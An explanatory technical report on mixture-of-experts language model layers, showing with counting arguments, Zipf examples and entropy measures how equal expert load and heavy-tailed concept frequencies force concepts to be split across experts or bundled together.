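# Equal expert load and heavy-tailed concept frequencies in mixture-of-experts models

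## What are experts, expert load and heavy-tailed concept frequencies?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer in a neural network contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. Many large language models now have such layers, and their developers usually train them so that every expert handles about the same amount of text. But the properties of text occur at very different rates. Commas, for example, are common, while closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, are rare. This matters to researchers trying to understand a model by finding one expert for each recurring property of its input, because properties with such different frequencies do not match experts that all handle similar amounts of text.

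### How the layer works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every layer passes this vector through an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and then through one feed-forward network that processes every token. An MoE layer replaces that network with E separate ones.

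Gated experts date from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the choice of experts sparse and tried layers of up to 131,072 experts. They wanted to add parameters without adding much computation per token, which is still the main attraction of MoEs. The open model OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion on each token (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on one public leaderboard were all MoEs.

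For a token with vector x, the layer does the following, in the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give:

1. The router, a single learned matrix W, multiplies x and yields one score per expert: h(x) = Wx.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one: pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).
3. The router picks the k experts with the largest pᵢ. Only these run.
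4. The layer adds up their outputs, each weighted by its pᵢ: y = Σ pᵢ(x) · FFNᵢ(x), where FFNᵢ is the feed-forward network of expert i and the sum covers the k chosen experts.

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the output is 0.64 times that of the first expert plus 0.24 times that of the second, and the model doesn't run the other two. Some models rescale the two weights so that they add up to one. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router and experts learn together from the same prediction errors, and any division of labour is a by-product.

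### Expert load and the balancing loss

Expert load is the share of token assignments that an expert receives over a stated set of tokens. If T tokens each go to k experts, there are kT assignments, and under perfect balance each of the E experts gets 1/E of them. The share of *tokens* that reach each expert is then k times as large, or k/E. The table gives both shares for five models under perfect balance. The expert counts for all models except OLMoE come from Li's (2026) survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

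| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Equal share of assignments | Tokens reaching each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 8 | 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 0.3% | 2.1% |

An equal-load target is any part of training that pushes all loads towards the same value. The standard one is an extra term in the training loss:

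balancing loss = α · E · Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here E is the number of experts, and the sum runs over all of them. The term fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's assignments that went to expert i. Pᵢ is the batch average of pᵢ(x), the probability the router assigned to expert i, whether or not it selected that expert. The weight α sets how much balance counts relative to predicting the next token. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which OLMoE also uses.

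The formula includes Pᵢ as well as fᵢ because fᵢ is based on a count of tokens, which usually stays the same when the router's weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Pᵢ varies smoothly, and the slope of the loss with respect to Pᵢ is α · E · fᵢ, so doubling an expert's load doubles the downward push on its probability. When routing is uniform, all fᵢ and Pᵢ equal 1/E and the loss is α. When one expert receives all the tokens and all the router probability, the loss is α · E, which is 64 times as large for 64 experts.

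Fedus and colleagues describe uniform routing as the minimum of this loss. This is a good guide, but it is not strictly true. For example, with two experts, three tokens and k = 1, the router could score two tokens 0.51 to 0.49 and the third 0 to 1. The loads would then be two thirds and one third, but the loss would be 0.89α, which is lower than the α of uniform routing.

The aim of this formula comes from the 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues, but that paper used two losses instead, each the square of a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). One evened out the experts' summed router weights, and the other evened out a smoothed estimate of how many examples each expert received. The Switch Transformer used the single product above, a simplification that follows work from 2018 and 2020. Later papers, including OLMoE's, often mistakenly credit the product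 to the 2017 paper. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still presents the product as a standard remedy. Some developers instead adjust a per-expert bias up or down after each batch, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model family that combines such a bias with a balancing loss inside each sequence.

### Why developers balance at all

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for balancing load across experts. One is hardware. A large model's experts sit on different processors, and each training step takes as long as the busiest processor needs. Some systems also fix in advance how many tokens an expert can take. In the Switch Transformer, this capacity is the number of tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, times a safety factor. With 6,400 tokens, 64 experts and a factor of 1.25, each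 expert has room for 125 tokens, and any further tokens skip the expert computation and go directly to the next layer. Strictly, the hardware only requires equal load across processors, each of which may hold several experts, so *DeepSeekMoE* puts a small weight on balance between experts and a larger one on balance between processors.

The other reason is router collapse. Shazeer and colleagues observed that an unconstrained router tends to settle on the same few experts, and that the imbalance reinforces itself because the favoured experts get more training, improve, and so receive still more tokens. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) models this loop in a small idealised setting. If pᵢ is the share of traffic that expert i gets and ℓᵢ is its current prediction loss, the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ grows at the rate ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ. A slightly better expert therefore gains traffic and learns faster, which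 widens the gap. With two experts, the one that starts with even slightly more traffic eventually gets all of it, provided that its initial loss is no higher than the other's.

Trained networks do collapse, but it is less clear how much this harms their predictions. In the 2017 experiments, the busiest expert in a recurrent language model with 256 experts and no balancing loss received 17.8 times the average load. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 with any of the balancing losses tried. Muennighoff and colleagues switched the loss off in a transformer and saw all tokens in the first layer go to one expert, then some to a second, while the others became "dead weights". The balanced model predicted better within a few billion tokens. Yet *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reports collapse in the early and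 late layers with almost no effect on validation perplexity, which was 10.674 without the loss and 10.667 with it. Perhaps the middle layers, where load stayed more even, were enough to keep the predictions accurate.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the loss, but they suspected that forcing a model to use all experts about equally could stop experts from specialising. They thought this might be why earlier studies had found so little specialisation.

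### Units that stand for one concept

Specialisation matters to interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Here, a *concept* is a recurring property of the input that a person could name, such as "closing bracket in LaTeX". A concept exists in the data whether or not the model has a unit for it. Its *concept frequency* is the share of tokens on which it is present. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several.

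Most single neurons in dense models don't correspond to a single concept. The usual explanation, given in *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), is superposition. A network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by laying them along nearly perpendicular directions, so each neuron takes part in many of them.

If each expert were monosemantic, meaning it handled a single concept, a log of which experts ran would also show which concepts the model was handling. The log would be easy to record because the router already makes a discrete choice of experts, and there are far fewer experts to label than neurons. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write descriptions for hundreds of experts, and they argue that experts do behave like narrow specialists, giving the closing of LaTeX brackets as an example. Ye and colleagues disagree. They find individual experts polysemantic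 and look for meaning in the *sequence* of experts that a token passes through from layer to layer. For example, a colon in a Python type annotation takes a visibly different path from a colon in a time of day.

An expert is itself a network with many neurons, so it can represent more than one feature monosemantically. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) counts these features in toy models and finds that some experts have several. Each feature is represented separately within such an expert, but the expert as a whole still responds to more than one concept, so knowing that it ran does not reveal which concept it responded to.

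Dai and colleagues had already named two ways in which experts fail to specialize in a separate concept each. In "knowledge hybridity", one expert covers very different kinds of knowledge, and in "knowledge redundancy", several experts learn the same thing. The corresponding terms here are *bundling*, giving several concepts to one expert, and *splitting*, sending the tokens of one concept to several experts. Dai and colleagues attributed hybridity to layers having too few experts, typically 8 or 16, and redundancy to common knowledge that tokens sent to different experts all need. Neither explanation involves how often a concept occurs.

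### Zipf's law

Word frequencies follow a pattern that the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup reported and the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made famous. In a long text, the r-th most common word has a frequency of roughly C/rˢ, where C is a constant and the exponent s is close to 1. The second most common word is therefore about half as common as the first, and the hundredth is about a hundredth as common. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, point out that this is odd, because speakers are free to choose their words. The table compares Zipf's law, with s = 1 and C set to match the most common word, with counts from about a million words of American English printed in 1961.

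| Rank | Word | Measured share of all words | Share under the 1/r rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | of | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 | and | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 10 | | | 0.69% |
| 100 | | | 0.069% |
| 1,000 | | | 0.0069% |
| 10,000 | | | 0.00069% |

The fit is rough, as the third row shows, but for experts the range of frequencies matters more than the exact fit. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution like this one, a few items are very common, most are rare, and there is no typical frequency that a designer could use to size an expert.

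A concept may cover thousands of words ("is a verb") or one use of a single character, and a token usually carries several concepts at once, so concept frequencies need not add up to 100%. There is some evidence that word frequencies remain heavy-tailed when related forms are counted together. Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, counted both word forms and lemmas, which group "run", "runs" and "ran" together, in long literary texts in four languages. Both followed a power law over several orders of magnitude. Applying this result to concepts in general is a natural extrapolation.

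### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want units for single concepts can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as an alternative to relying on experts. An SAE is a separate network trained on the vectors inside a finished model. It approximates each vector x as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder computes one number aⱼ ≥ 0 for each entry, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction for entry j and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping the number or total size of the non-zero aⱼ small. Each entry, together with its activation aⱼ, is called a *latent*. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has dimensions, and researchers hope that concepts which share neurons in the model will each get their own latent.

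An SAE resembles an MoE layer in that only a few of its many units are active on each token. But a latent is a single direction rather than a whole network, and training the SAE leaves the model unchanged. The basic SAE objective also has no equal-load target. It penalizes total activity, however unevenly the latents share it, so one latent can be active on a tenth of all tokens and another on one in a million. Several latents can still end up covering one concept, which is called feature splitting. Training an SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute, which Herbst and colleagues cite as a reason to interpret experts directly.

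### The conflict in one example

Suppose a layer has 64 experts and, to keep the counting simple, each token goes to one expert. Under equal load, each expert gets 1/64 of the tokens, or about 1.6%. If a concept such as "inside a quotation" is present on 8% of tokens, an expert that took all of them would carry about five times its share. Five experts can cover only 7.8% of tokens, so the concept's tokens must be split among at least six, and the router's log would show at least six different experts for the same concept. The general proof uses the same kind of counting.

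At the other end, suppose that closing brackets in LaTeX make up 0.01% of tokens. An expert that received all of them would fill less than 1% of its allowance. The rest must come from other concepts, and if those are equally rare, it takes about 155 of them to fill the expert, whether or not they are related to brackets.

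## Why does equal load force concepts to be split or bundled?

Counting the tokens of all concepts together gives a stronger result than the quotation and LaTeX bracket examples, which considered one concept at a time. Unless every concept is equally common, no router can give each concept its own expert and also load the experts equally, however well it has learned to tell concepts apart. The derivation and numbers below were worked out for this report, not taken from a paper.

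The derivation starts with a simplified layer in which every token carries exactly one concept, the router sends each token to exactly one expert (top-1 routing, or k = 1), and all expert loads are exactly equal. Routing to several experts per token is covered at the end. How far real text and models depart from the other two assumptions is a separate question.

### Counting tokens

Take N concepts and E experts. Let pᵢ be the frequency of concept i. Since each token has one concept, these frequencies add up to 1. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of concept i's tokens that the router sends to expert j. For each concept, these shares also add up to 1, because every token goes somewhere. Concept i then contributes pᵢAᵢⱼ to the load of expert j, and equal load means that for every expert j

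Σᵢ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ = 1/E

A small case shows how the matrix A behaves. Suppose there are four experts, each due 25% of the tokens, and four concepts with frequencies of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. One assignment that satisfies the equation is:

| Concept | Frequency | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
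| D | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are as many experts as concepts, but A fills two experts, B fills one, and C and D have to share one.

The general statements follow because no term in the sum can be negative, so each term is at most the total: pᵢAᵢⱼ ≤ 1/E.

- **Splitting.** Suppose m experts receive tokens of concept i. Each takes at most 1/E of all tokens, so pᵢ ≤ m/E, and therefore m ≥ E·pᵢ. The number of experts is whole, so the concept needs at least ⌈E·pᵢ⌉ of them (E·pᵢ rounded up). Any concept more common than 1/E needs at least two.
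- **Bundling.** An expert that takes all the tokens of a concept rarer than 1/E has 1/E − pᵢ of its load still to fill. Only other concepts can fill it.
- **One-to-one matching.** If each concept has one expert and each expert one concept, every load is simply the frequency of one concept. Equal loads then require pᵢ = 1/E for all i.

The same inequality limits how many experts can be monosemantic. A monosemantic expert must get its full 1/E share of all tokens from a single concept, so concept i can fill at most ⌊E·pᵢ⌋ experts on its own (E·pᵢ rounded down). A concept that makes up less than 1/E of all tokens can't fill any.

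More data or a better router would not remove these limits, because they depend only on token counts. Training could avoid them by leaving the load unequal. For example, if an expert may carry twice the average load, a concept needs only about half as many experts.

Others have described this conflict. Yang (2025), in *Latent Prototype Routing*, treats routing as clustering and observes that clusters of similar tokens differ greatly in size. Routing by similarity alone therefore gives uneven loads, and forcing strictly equal loads reduces "semantic purity". Li writes that a model may need uneven specialisation, but its hardware needs even loads. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on running trained MoE models efficiently, attributes overloaded "hot" experts and underused "cold" ones to the Zipf-like frequencies of tokens. None of these sources gives the number of affected concepts, which depends on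 how often each concept occurs.

### A Zipf example with 64 experts

Suppose there are 100,000 concepts and the concept of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The frequencies must add up to 1, so we divide each 1/r by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000, which is about 12.09. The concept of rank r therefore has a frequency of about 1/(12.09·r). With 64 experts, equal load gives each expert a share of 1/64, or about 1.56%.

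| Rank | Frequency | Frequency ÷ expert share | Fewest experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.27% | 5.29 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.14% | 2.65 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.76% | 1.76 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.07% | 1.32 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.65% | 1.06 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.38% | 0.88 | 1 |

The router has to split only the first five concepts, which together make up 18.9% of tokens, enough to fill 12.1 experts. The remaining 99,995 concepts fill the other 51.9 experts, an average of about 1,900 concepts per expert.

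Rounding down each value in the third column and adding the results gives the largest possible number of monosemantic experts, 5 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. At least 54 of the 64 experts must therefore handle more than one concept, and the other ten cover only five concepts.

Some bundling would happen even without equal load, because there are 100,000 concepts and only 64 experts. A router without a load target could give each of the 63 most common concepts its own expert and send everything else to the 64th. That would make 63 experts monosemantic, compared with ten under equal load, and no concept would be split. But the last expert would handle 99,937 concepts and 60.9% of all tokens, about 39 times the average load, which is the kind of overload developers introduced balancing to avoid.

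### Balanced assignments always exist

This argument may seem to conflict with a proof by Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, that experts can have equal loads and still handle separate regions of the input. For top-1 routing, they pick any direction in the space of token vectors, sort the tokens by their position along it, and cut the sorted list into E blocks of equal size, one per expert. Each block occupies a slab of space that doesn't overlap with the others, so every expert gets its own region and exactly 1/E of the tokens.

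The regions are separate, but they need not follow the boundaries of concepts. Suppose the chosen direction sorted the tokens in the Zipf example perfectly by concept, with the most common first. The first concept would occupy the first 8.27% of the list. The first five cuts, at 1.56%, 3.13%, 4.69%, 6.25% and 7.81%, would all fall inside it. The last slab would contain the rarest concepts, about 17,200 of them. Hu and colleagues prove that experts can have disjoint sets of *tokens*, but those experts can still share concepts.

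*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler construction to show that a balanced assignment exists, dealing the experts out to the tokens in rotation. This ignores the tokens' content, so it would scatter any common concept over nearly all the experts. To get a better assignment, the layer described in *BASE Layers* (2021) scores every token against every expert and then computes the balanced assignment with the highest total score.

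Neitemeier and colleagues prove that one number per expert is enough to support this best balanced assignment, apart from ties. The number is a bias that the router adds to the expert's score for every token alike. Their training method, which builds on earlier work, sets the biases as follows for top-1 routing:

1. For each token, find the score an expert has to beat in order to be chosen.
2. For each expert, compute how large a bias it would need to beat that score, token by token.
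3. Sort these required biases and set the expert's bias at the point where a fraction 1/E of the tokens lies below it.

This procedure also determines which tokens of a common concept move to other experts. Suppose one expert initially has the highest score for every token of the most common concept, which makes up 8.27% of the text. Its bias has to fall until it receives only 1.56% of the text. If it takes only tokens of this concept, it keeps the roughly 19% of them on which its score leads the other experts' by the most, and the rest go to experts that the router originally ranked lower. This split might match a real difference within the concept, such as opening versus closing quotation marks, but the bias rule does not require one.

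### Adding experts moves the threshold

Equal load prevents a one-to-one match between experts and concepts even when there are enough experts. Dai and colleagues thought experts covered mixed knowledge because there were too few of them. With 100,000 experts, there is one for every concept in the example, and the router could match them perfectly if there were no equal-load target. Under equal load, each expert must take 0.001% of the tokens. Since 8,271 concepts are more common than that, each of them needs more than one expert, and the most common needs at least 8,272.

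The other 91,729 concepts are still too rare to fill an expert each. They account for 20.6% of the tokens, so they can fill only about 20,600 experts, with an average of between four and five concepts per expert. Up to 75,886 experts could be monosemantic, but all of them would be duplicates or near-duplicates serving the 8,271 common concepts. A researcher who labelled them would find thousands of experts with the same label and none reserved for a rarer concept.

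The rarest concept can fill an expert by itself only if each expert's share of the load shrinks to that concept's frequency, 1 in 1.209 million. The layer would then need about 1.2 million experts, and the most common concept would fill 100,000 of them. In general, the number of experts required is 1 divided by the lowest frequency, and the number filled by the most common concept is its frequency divided by the lowest frequency.

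Even 1.209 million experts are not quite enough for every expert to be monosemantic. The second concept fills 50,000 experts and the third fills 33,333, with a third of an expert's load left over. Such remainders have to share experts. At best, about 1.167 million experts would have a single concept. Hu and colleagues cite a proposed design on this scale, called Mixture of a Million Experts. But current large models have hundreds of experts per layer, so if their concepts are anything like those in the example, the main consequence for them is bundling.

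### Measuring the trade-off in bits

Counting the affected concepts treats a concept that spreads over two experts like one that spreads over thousands. Entropy gives a finer measure. The entropy of the concepts,

H(concept) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ),

is the uncertainty about which concept a random token carries, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a choice among 64 equally likely options has 6 bits.

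Two conditional entropies measure bundling and splitting. H(concept given expert) measures bundling. It is the average uncertainty about the concept once the expert is known, so it is zero if every expert is monosemantic and grows as experts handle more concepts. H(expert given concept) measures splitting. It is the average uncertainty about the expert once the concept is known, so it is zero if each concept always goes to the same expert.

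The joint uncertainty about concept and expert is the same whichever of the two comes first:

H(concept) + H(expert given concept) = H(expert) + H(concept given expert)

Under equal load, all E experts are equally likely, so H(expert) = log₂E. Rearranging gives

H(concept given expert) − H(expert given concept) = H(concept) − log₂E

or bundling minus splitting on the left, and on the right a number that depends only on the text and the number of experts. Training can change both terms on the left, but under equal load it cannot change the difference.

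In the small case with four experts, concepts are bundled only in expert 4, which receives C and D in a ratio of 3 to 2. This gives 0.97 bits of uncertainty on a quarter of the tokens, or 0.24 bits overall. Only concept A is split, which gives 1 bit on half the tokens, or 0.50 bits overall. Bundling minus splitting is therefore −0.26 bits. The right-hand side is H(concept) − log₂4 = 1.74 − 2, which is also −0.26 bits.

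In the Zipf example, H(concept) is about 11.5 bits and the entropy of 64 equally loaded experts is 6 bits, so bundling exceeds splitting by about 5.5 bits under every equal-load assignment. If the router ignores concepts, splitting is 6 bits and bundling is about 11.5. A better router can reduce both by the same amount, but it can't bring bundling below 5.5 bits, because splitting can't be negative.

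In fact both stop a little earlier. No expert can receive more than 1/(E·pᵢ) of concept i's tokens, so a concept more common than 1/E contributes at least pᵢ log₂(E·pᵢ) bits of splitting. By the same reasoning, a concept rarer than 1/E contributes at least pᵢ log₂(1/(E·pᵢ)) bits of bundling. Adding up these contributions gives a floor for each quantity:

| Experts | Concepts the router must split | Most experts that can be monosemantic | Least bundling | Least splitting |
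|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 10 | 5.8 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 2,887 | 238 | 1,341 | 2.2 bits | 2.2 bits |
| 100,000 | 8,271 | 75,886 | 0.4 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 1.209 million | nearly all | 1.167 million | about 0 | 8.7 bits |

In the second row, log₂E equals H(concept) and the two floors are equal. Knowing the expert still leaves, on average, as much uncertainty about the concept as a choice among four or five equally likely ones. As the number of experts rises past this point, the larger problem changes from bundling to splitting.

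Similar measures have long been used to study clustering. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) scores a clustering on two scales from 0 to 1. Homogeneity is 1 − H(class given cluster)/H(class), and completeness is 1 − H(cluster given class)/H(cluster). With concepts as classes and experts as clusters, bundling lowers homogeneity and splitting lowers completeness. Rosenberg and Hirschberg say the scores "run roughly in opposition", since a single cluster for all items gives perfect completeness and a separate cluster for each item gives perfect homogeneity.

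Equal load rules out the single big cluster and makes homogeneity equal to completeness times log₂E/H(concept). That ratio is 0.52 in the example with 64 experts, so even a router that never split a concept would score only 0.52 for homogeneity. Some splitting is unavoidable, which lowers the limits to about 0.95 for completeness and 0.50 for homogeneity.

### Equal load also makes the expert log more informative

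Information theory also gives an argument for equal load. Su and Liu (2026), in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE*, treat the router as a communication channel whose output is the choice of expert. The information this choice carries about the input can't exceed its entropy, H(expert), which is largest when all loads are equal. They conclude that balancing raises the information the choice is guaranteed to carry.

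In the Zipf example, the choice among 64 experts under equal load can carry up to about 5.7 bits about the concept, which is 6 bits minus the loss from unavoidable splitting. The choices of the unbalanced router with 63 monosemantic experts carry only 2.9 bits, because most tokens go to the one remaining expert, which narrows down their concepts very little. This router also has more bundling by the entropy measure, 8.6 bits against 5.8, although all of it is in that one expert.

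Under equal load, the choice of expert is therefore still informative, but a researcher can't read it as a one-to-one match between experts and concepts. The balanced router is better for predicting the concept from the expert, while the unbalanced router is better for giving each expert a short, accurate label, because 63 of its 64 labels would be exact.

The method used to reach equal load also matters. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measures how much information the choice among 64 experts carries about which of seven domains a text belongs to. Each increase in the balancing weight α made loads more even and reduced this information. Yet two methods that adjust biases produced more even loads than the highest α tried and also kept more of the information. Some of the loss under a strong penalty must therefore come from the penalty rather than from equal load.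 Domains are much broader than the concepts in the Zipf example, so the measurement does not test the floors in the table. It does support one step of the derivation, because H(expert) stayed within 3% of its maximum in every model reported, which for 64 experts is within 0.18 bits of the log₂E in the identity.

### Several experts per token

Most large MoE models send each token to k > 1 of their E experts, so under equal load each expert handles a fraction k/E of the tokens. Neitemeier and colleagues define a balanced assignment this way, and *MoE Lens* (2026) uses the same fraction as the baseline for judging whether an expert receives unusually many tokens from one domain.

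Aᵢⱼ is now the share of concept i's tokens that reach expert j, whether or not they also reach other experts. These shares add up to k for each concept, and equal load becomes Σᵢ pᵢAᵢⱼ = k/E. One expert can receive every token of a concept only if pᵢ ≤ k/E. A more common concept needs at least ⌈E·pᵢ/k⌉ experts for each of its tokens to reach at least one of them.

Spreading over k experts no longer counts as splitting, because every token has to go to k experts anyway. A concept avoids splitting if all its tokens go to the *same* k experts. For the entropy identity, pick one of a token's k experts at random. Even a concept that always uses the same k experts then leaves log₂k bits of uncertainty about the expert. Counting only splitting beyond that amount, the identity becomes

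bundling − extra splitting = H(concept) − log₂(E/k)

so a layer with E experts and k active behaves, for this purpose, like a top-1 layer with E/k experts. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, the larger of two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 384 routed experts and activates 6, which is the same ratio as 64 experts with one active. The 5.5-bit difference in the Zipf example applies to it unchanged. (Both DeepSeek-V4 models also have one shared expert per layer that processes every token and does not take part in the choice.) The model card of *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts with 16 selected, a ratio of 56.

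The table applies the Zipf frequencies to several models' settings. It assumes exactly equal loads and uses the example's concepts, not measured ones.

| Model | Experts | Active | Most tokens per expert | Concepts the router must split | Most experts that can be monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5 MoE | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 1 | 4 |
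| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 3 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 4 | 153 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 5 | 69 |

In OLMoE, one expert can take all the tokens of the most common concept without exceeding the load ceiling, so no concept has to split. But no concept has enough tokens to fill an expert, so all 64 experts must bundle concepts. Activating more experts per token reduces splitting but increases bundling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the opposite balance. Its most common concept would have to spread over at least 32 experts, rather than the six it would use if its tokens always took the same route.

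When several experts are active, however, a researcher can also look at which *set* of experts ran, and the counting argument doesn't limit sets the way it limits single experts. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, so OLMoE's router could in principle give each of the 100,000 concepts its own set while keeping the loads very nearly equal. Every expert would then be polysemantic, but the set would identify the concept. Ye and colleagues similarly look for meaning in a token's sequence of experts across layers.

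## Which assumptions does the argument need, and do they hold?

The counting argument has five premises. It assumes that concept frequencies are heavy-tailed, that the list of concepts is fixed, that one expert should represent one concept, that each token carries one concept, and that the expert is the unit that must be monosemantic. Whether frequencies are heavy-tailed and how many concepts a token carries are empirical questions. Matching each concept with a single expert, and judging whole experts rather than the neurons inside them, are choices a researcher makes in defining what to look for. The list of concepts is partly a choice and partly empirical, because people can choose how finely to divide text but not how often each division occurs.

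### Are concept frequencies heavy-tailed?

Word frequencies are certainly heavy-tailed. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) found that the 2,500 most common words make up 74.4% of one web corpus and 75.5% of another. The 1/r rule from the Zipf example, with 100,000 items, would give 69%.

The evidence for the exact rule is weaker. *Zipf's law in 50 languages* (2018) reports that the curves for all 50 languages deviate from it, with three segments of different slopes. *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts* (2015) finds that the exponent varies from text to text. The table therefore repeats the example with 64 experts and 100,000 concepts for several exponents s, with the frequency at rank r proportional to 1/rˢ.

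| Exponent s | Most common concept | Concepts the router must split | Most experts that can be monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally common) | 0.001% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 5 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 19.6% | 8 | 26 |

A steeper frequency curve means more splitting of concepts across experts, but also more monosemantic experts, because the common concepts can fill more of them. Even at s = 1.2, at least 38 of the 64 experts have to handle more than one concept.

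Concept frequencies, like word frequencies, have long tails. Chan, Huang and colleagues counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of the open model OLMo 2 (*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, 2026). China had 441 million mentions and Luxembourg had 6.8 million, a ratio of 65, and many territories had far fewer. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt searched 7.4 trillion tokens for people, places, organisations, works of art and products, and found a long tail in each group (*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, 2026). Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in collections of captioned images, and found that over two thirds had almost negligible frequencies (*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, 2024).

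None of these counts is neutral, because each starts from somebody's list. Udandarao and colleagues took their concepts from 27 datasets for testing models, so their list contains things that researchers thought worth testing. Mozafari and colleagues sampled theirs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Counts from a database are also not a good substitute for counts from the text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares how often the same entities occur in Wikidata and in a training corpus, and the two sets of counts have a correlation of only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale.

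Anyone counting concepts also has to decide what qualifies as a mention. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) pools synonyms such as "cash machine" and "ATM", then uses a language model to discard captions in which the word means something else. Mozafari and colleagues dropped ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States, which avoids counting pronouns as countries but loses some real mentions. These decisions affect the counts of the rarest concepts most. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out entities with a count of zero, because a zero may only mean that the software failed to recognise the name. A text search can't find a concept like "inside a quotation", because no particular word marks it. An SAE's dictionary would include concepts without names, but researchers choose how many entries it has.

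Whole numbers come closest to a list of concepts whose breadth the researcher did not choose. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. The frequency of a number n fell roughly as 1/n², with peaks at round numbers. In English, the size of the number alone explained 82% of the variance in log frequency. This is a narrow family of concepts, but it shows that long tails can appear without mixing broad concepts with narrow ones.

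So the premise that concept frequencies are heavy-tailed is well supported, although nobody knows the true exponent for concepts in general. The impossibility result requires a weaker assumption. Equal load prevents a one-to-one match between concepts and experts if any two concepts differ in frequency, and the tail only determines how bad the mismatch is. Even if all 100,000 concepts were equally common, 64 experts would have to handle more than 1,500 each. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) makes this pigeonhole argument without mentioning frequency: text has many more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so some categories must share an expert.

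### Is there a fixed list of concepts?

The frequency of a concept depends on how broad it is. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, gives the example of "thing" and "submarine". Every submarine is a thing, so the broader noun applies more often. His figures for parts of speech in a corpus of spoken Dutch show how much the choice of grain can matter:

| Part of speech | Share of all words | Different words | Average share per word |
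|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 6.0% | 5 | 1.2% |
| Pronouns | 17.8% | 86 | 0.2% |
| Verbs | 17.5% | 24,371 | 0.0007% |
| Nouns | 13.1% | 91,762 | 0.00014% |

The average article is over 8,000 times as common as the average noun, but nouns as a class are only about twice as common as articles. The range of frequencies is huge across individual words but only about three to one across these four classes.

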